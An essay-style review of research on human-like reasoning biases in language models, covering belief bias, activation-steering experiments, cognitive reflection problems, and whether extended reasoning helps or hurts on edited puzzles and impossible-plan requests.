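*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* started from the hypothesis that smaller models leak less, and *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports later evidence that larger models leak more. Gonen and colleagues found only a small increase with model size. On one measure, the untuned Llama 2 models scored 73, 74 and 76 percent from smallest to largest, and the two untuned Llama 3 models scored the same as each other.

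Leakage is closer to representativeness than the errors on ciphers and capitals are, because the answer resembles something in the prompt. It could contribute to conjunction errors, but the models had to continue a text, not estimate a probability, so the results don't show whether the same process affects probability judgments.

### Belief bias in people and models

Belief bias is the best-studied case because researchers have compared people with models and also changed the models' internals. One argument starts from "all students read" and "some people who read also write essays", and concludes that some students write essays. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 percent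 of the time.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave arguments to people and to five language models. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same type. On a much easier task, completing statements such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", neither people nor models were significantly less accurate when the right answer was unbelievable. Memorised answers can't explain the similarity, since the items were newly written.

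Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten models. They used 1,280 arguments and counted a conclusion as plausible if it was true in the real world. The table shows how accurate one model, Qwen2.5-32B, was when it answered immediately.

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|
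| Valid argument | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

They defined the content effect as the average advantage when plausibility agrees with logic:

content effect = ½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348

A score of zero would mean that plausibility had no effect, and a score of 1 that it completely determined the answers.

The researchers then recorded the model's internal numbers just before it answered. They averaged these over the arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. This gave a vector that points from "invalid" to "valid". In a separate task, the model judged whether statements were true, and the same subtraction gave a vector for plausibility. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the validity and plausibility vectors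 of the two main models. It was between −0.17 and 0.13 for validity and two control concepts, one of which was whether a request is harmful.

Models with more similar vectors also had stronger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a similarity 0.1 higher went with a content effect about 0.06 higher. But the content effect may partly cause the similarity, because Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, which already favoured plausible conclusions. By our calculation from the table, roughly 70 percent of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35 percent of those it called invalid. This bias would put some plausibility into the validity vector. When the models reasoned step by step, the content effect nearly vanished but the vectors stayed about as similar. The bias therefore can't fully explain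 the similarity, and similar vectors are not enough to produce the error.

To test for a causal link, Bertolazzi and colleagues added one task's vector to the model's internal numbers, or subtracted it, during the other task. In some of the later layers, the plausibility vector reversed most of the model's judgments about validity, and the validity vector reversed most of its judgments about truth. The two judgments therefore share something that influences the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues believe the model mixes the two concepts, but the effect could also come partly from a general tendency towards positive answers, since "valid" and "true" are both positive.

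They also tried to remove the bias by subtracting the model's average internal state during the truth task from its average during the validity task, then adding 1.5 times the difference at one layer. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. But Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so it still made nearly as many mistakes, though they were less connected to plausibility. The paper reports 96.7 percent accuracy for Qwen3-14B after the change, the same figure it reports for step-by-step reasoning, which may be a copying error.

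Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models mix validity with truth because most valid arguments in training text have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model would then have little opportunity to learn that the two are different. Researchers could test this by training models on text in which validity and truth are less closely connected.

### Looking for representativeness inside a model

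Belief bias differs from representativeness, because a conclusion can be true without being typical of anything. But the method would suit the question about Jason. Researchers could obtain one vector from questions about how much a person resembles a typical computer scientist, and another from questions about how likely the person is to be one. If adding the resemblance vector changed the probability judgments, that would be causal evidence for something like attribute substitution. As in tests of behaviour, the profession that fits the description better would need to be the rarer one in some of the questions.

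The closest existing work is *CogBias*, whose judgment questions cover base-rate neglect and three other biases. *CogBias* trained a simple classifier on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to distinguish prompts that recommended relying on similar past examples from prompts that warned against doing so. The classifier was 99.8 percent accurate, but it may have detected the advice in the prompt rather than a bias in the model's judgment.

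The researchers also subtracted the corresponding direction from the models' internal states, which reduced biased answers to the judgment questions by 28 percent. Changing these states therefore affects the answers, but the experiment does not identify the mechanism behind the bias. Across the four families of bias they tested, subtracting random directions worked almost as well, and the learned directions were ahead by only 1.6 percent. In Qwen, the subtraction also lowered scores on unrelated tests by 19 percentage points, so much of the reduction may have come from disrupting the model in general.

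## Does step-by-step reasoning remove the errors?

Language models usually do better on algebra and probability problems when they write out their reasoning. On edited versions of well-known puzzles, long reasoning can make them do worse, because it often leads them back to the original puzzle's answer.

### Fast answers and slow corrections

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on mental shortcuts, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. On this dual-process account, an intuitive answer to a hard question comes to mind first, and slower thought sometimes corrects it. Attribute substitution, in which people swap a hard question for an easier one, fits the account well because people usually do it without noticing.

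The account predicts that people will make fewer errors when they think for longer and more errors when they are distracted, so Kahneman proposed repeating the 2001 experiment with distracted participants. But a mistake that looks intuitive does not prove that someone failed to think, because careful reasoning can also go wrong.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) explains why the account might apply to models. A model predicts each token in a single automatic pass through the network, which resembles System 1. But each pass also takes in everything the model has written so far, so written reasoning can work like the notepad a person uses for a long calculation. If the analogy holds, models that write more before answering should make fewer intuitive errors.

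### Intuitive errors in ten OpenAI models

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems modelled on the cognitive reflection test. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents. The tempting answer is 40 cents, but then the potato would cost $1.40 and the two together $1.80.

They also used 50 questions with a false premise, like the one about Moses. One was who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, although the church is in Barcelona. When a model missed a false premise, the researchers counted the error as intuitive only if the model had learned the relevant fact.

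The smallest and oldest of the ten models rarely gave the intuitive wrong answer to the reflection problems, but only because they did not understand the questions. These errors became common as models improved, then fell sharply with ChatGPT. The table shows the last version of GPT-3 in the study, the two versions of ChatGPT and 455 people. The human figure for false premises comes from the preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022).

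| | Reflection problems correct | Intuitive errors on reflection problems | False premises spotted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 18% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 74% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% |

Both versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote out some reasoning in most of their answers to the reflection problems. To test how much this helped, Hagendorff and colleagues told them to answer as briefly as possible, without explanation. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95 to 88 percent, and its intuitive errors rose from 0 to 10 percent. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. Written reasoning therefore explains little of the improvement over GPT-3.

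The researchers also told GPT-3 to use algebra. Its intuitive errors dropped from 80 to 29 percent, but its accuracy reached only 28 percent, because in 43 percent of cases it avoided the trap but made another mistake. Worked examples helped more. On problems about something that doubles every day, seven examples raised its accuracy from 12 to 92 percent. The answer to these problems, as with the lily pads, is always one day less than the total.

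ChatGPT may have learned such patterns from similar problems in its training data. This is a weaker explanation for the false premises, which have little in common with one another. Human feedback during training is another possible explanation. The preprint argues that model size is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI made the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT by fine-tuning the same GPT-3 model that had done badly.

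### Beliefs and preferences

Bini and colleagues asked 12 models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, such as the one about Jack the engineer, and six about preferences. They found opposite trends for the two kinds of question, whereas a general increase in reflection should make models more rational on both.

Larger and newer models answered questions about beliefs more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten of these questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

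In the first part of one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second part, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both choices are between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

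Bini and colleagues suggest that human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the correct statistical answer, but they did not test either idea. When they gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors and told them to avoid those mistakes, rational answers to three questions about risk fell by about 29 percent.

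### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing an old model with a new one mixes the effect of reasoning with the effects of every other change in training. Some recent models allow a better comparison because the user can switch extended reasoning on or off.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used this to test the dual-process prediction directly. Seven models made 30 managerial decisions, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature, such as a number that might pull an estimate towards it (anchoring). The decisions covered six biases, but not representativeness. The cleanest comparisons were between reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and reasoning did not reliably reduce the irrelevant feature's influence in either model.

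Anchoring was the only bias that matched the human direction in all seven models. Framing effects were reliably in the opposite direction, so the trend towards human-like preferences in Bini and colleagues' models may not have continued, although the two studies used different questions. Kraishan could easily have missed a modest benefit of reasoning, because the study had only five questions per bias and GPT-5.1 wrote fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning on average.

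Reasoning sometimes made models clearly worse at edited puzzles. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited well-known logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems so that they needed a different solution. They made 80 puzzles and 84 mathematics problems and ran each 16 times. The table shows the four models they tested both with and without reasoning. The mathematics columns cover the 34 problems adapted from the AIME, an American school competition.

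| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | Mathematics, reasoning off | Mathematics, reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Jang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step in both modes, so the comparison is between a short written solution ("off") and a long thinking phase followed by a short written solution ("on"). The puzzles were variations on only ten ideas, so the scores depend heavily on how the models handled those ten.

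One of the ten is Fibonacci's puzzle about a pair of rabbits that breeds every month. In the edited version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so there is never more than one pair. The model gave this answer without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, its output called the literal reading trivial, treated the infertility as temporary instead and gave the usual Fibonacci sequence.

Jang and colleagues had another model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each solution reflected the edited condition. For Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, the share that did rose from 84 percent with reasoning off to 96 percent with it on, while accuracy fell by 30 points. The model therefore usually noticed the change, unlike people in the Moses illusion, who overlook it. In reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, later paragraphs tended to resemble the original solution more than earlier ones did.

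Cutting the reasoning short helped on the edited problems, but it is not a general remedy because the original problems need the long calculation. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy rose from 29.6 to 51.5 percent on the edited AIME problems but fell from 72.8 to 28.7 percent on the originals.

The models sometimes treated an unusual condition as a typing error, which would be reasonable if misquoted problems were common. Jang and colleagues tested three hints to the effect that the problem contained no such errors and should be followed as written. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the edited AIME problems to 42.7 percent, about the same as with reasoning off. This gives some support to the ecological defence, at least for one model. But the margins of error are wide, and the model still got most of the problems wrong.

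*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning on puzzles of increasing size. The models without it did as well or better on small puzzles, the models with it did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds failed on the largest. Most of the edited logic puzzles are easy when read literally, so long reasoning might not help with them, just as it did not help with the small puzzles.

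Gemini's puzzle scores show that reasoning does not always do harm. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also did much better than GPT-4o on Malek and colleagues' simplified puzzles, though they differ from GPT-4o in more than reasoning. The effect on riddles like the cowboy's is unknown because Fascendini and colleagues collected no answers with extended reasoning. They switched reasoning off for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept exceeding the provider's time limit.

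### Noticing a problem and carrying on

A model can also state the decisive fact and then answer as if it did not matter. Wu and colleagues often found this in SaliTrap, a set of requests for plans that cannot work. The best model avoided only 54.8 percent of the traps. One request asks how to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, with at most 8 kilograms per trip and a charge of 8 yuan per trip. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the plan fails because the sand would run out of the bottom.

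Depending on the model, between 13 and 44 percent of all responses pointed out the problem early and supplied the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 had the highest rate. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2 percent of the time after recognising a trap, but this figure excludes requests it rejected outright. Including them lowers it to about 56 percent.

Wu and colleagues then returned to the cases in which four of the models had pointed out the problem but still complied. They removed the task and asked only whether the premise was possible, and the models answered correctly in 90 to 97 percent of cases. They conclude that the original task suppresses knowledge the models have. The result supports this for the retested cases, but the models had already shown the relevant knowledge in those cases by pointing out the problem. It provides little evidence about the requests for which the models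 never mentioned a problem.

SaliTrap did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek's R1, which always reasons before answering, avoided only 23.8 percent of the traps, so reasoning is not enough to prevent these errors. But that rate probably makes R1 look worse than it is, because Wu and colleagues selected the requests using the failures of four models, including R1.

Wu and colleagues also found that an open instruction to check first whether the task was possible raised GLM-5.1's avoidance rate from 25.9 to 57.4 percent. A stricter prompt, which required a one-sentence verdict as the first step, raised it only to 43.8 percent. They suspect that the model sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and did not use it.

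### Reflection or a learned method?

Some of these results look like human reflection. GPT-3 made fewer intuitive errors when it used algebra, and in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the influence of a believable conclusion. But GPT-4 solved most reflection problems without writing out any steps, so its immediate answers must have improved too. People can also develop good intuitions through practice, which is different from correcting a bad intuition by reflecting on it.

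Results on the edited puzzles are harder to reconcile with the dual-process account, in which the intuitive error comes first and slower thought may correct it. Qwen3-32B often began with the right reading and then reached the familiar mistake as it reasoned.

A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes a model more likely to use a method it practised in training, which helps when the method suits the question and hurts when it doesn't. This would also explain why GPT-4o combined the base rate with Jason's description once the prompt said "compute", and why o1 applied the conjunction rule to a question about Linda with no conjunction.

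Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, provide further evidence for this explanation. They gave models 200 short arguments of ten types and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Reasoning models were almost perfect when formal logic and everyday judgment agreed, and usually followed formal logic when the two disagreed.

Standard logic counts any "if" statement with a false first part as true, so it allows the step from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this step, but the reasoning models nearly always accepted it. Models without extended reasoning, when told to think step by step, often came closer to everyday judgment, even when they were built from the same pretrained model as a reasoning model.

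Instructions to use common sense only partly changed this. Ozeki and colleagues assigned the everyday answers themselves, so the study compares models with what experts expect ordinary readers to answer. Still, if the models had only become more reflective, they should have followed the instruction better. The results suggest that they instead learned to favor formal rules, which are the right standard for Linda and Jason but not for every question.

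None of these experiments compared answers with and without reasoning on questions like Linda's or Jason's. If reasoning mainly applies practised methods, it should reduce conjunction errors on new personality sketches and bring the two answers about Jason closer to the ninefold ratio. But it should make answers worse on questions that resemble Linda's without containing a conjunction.
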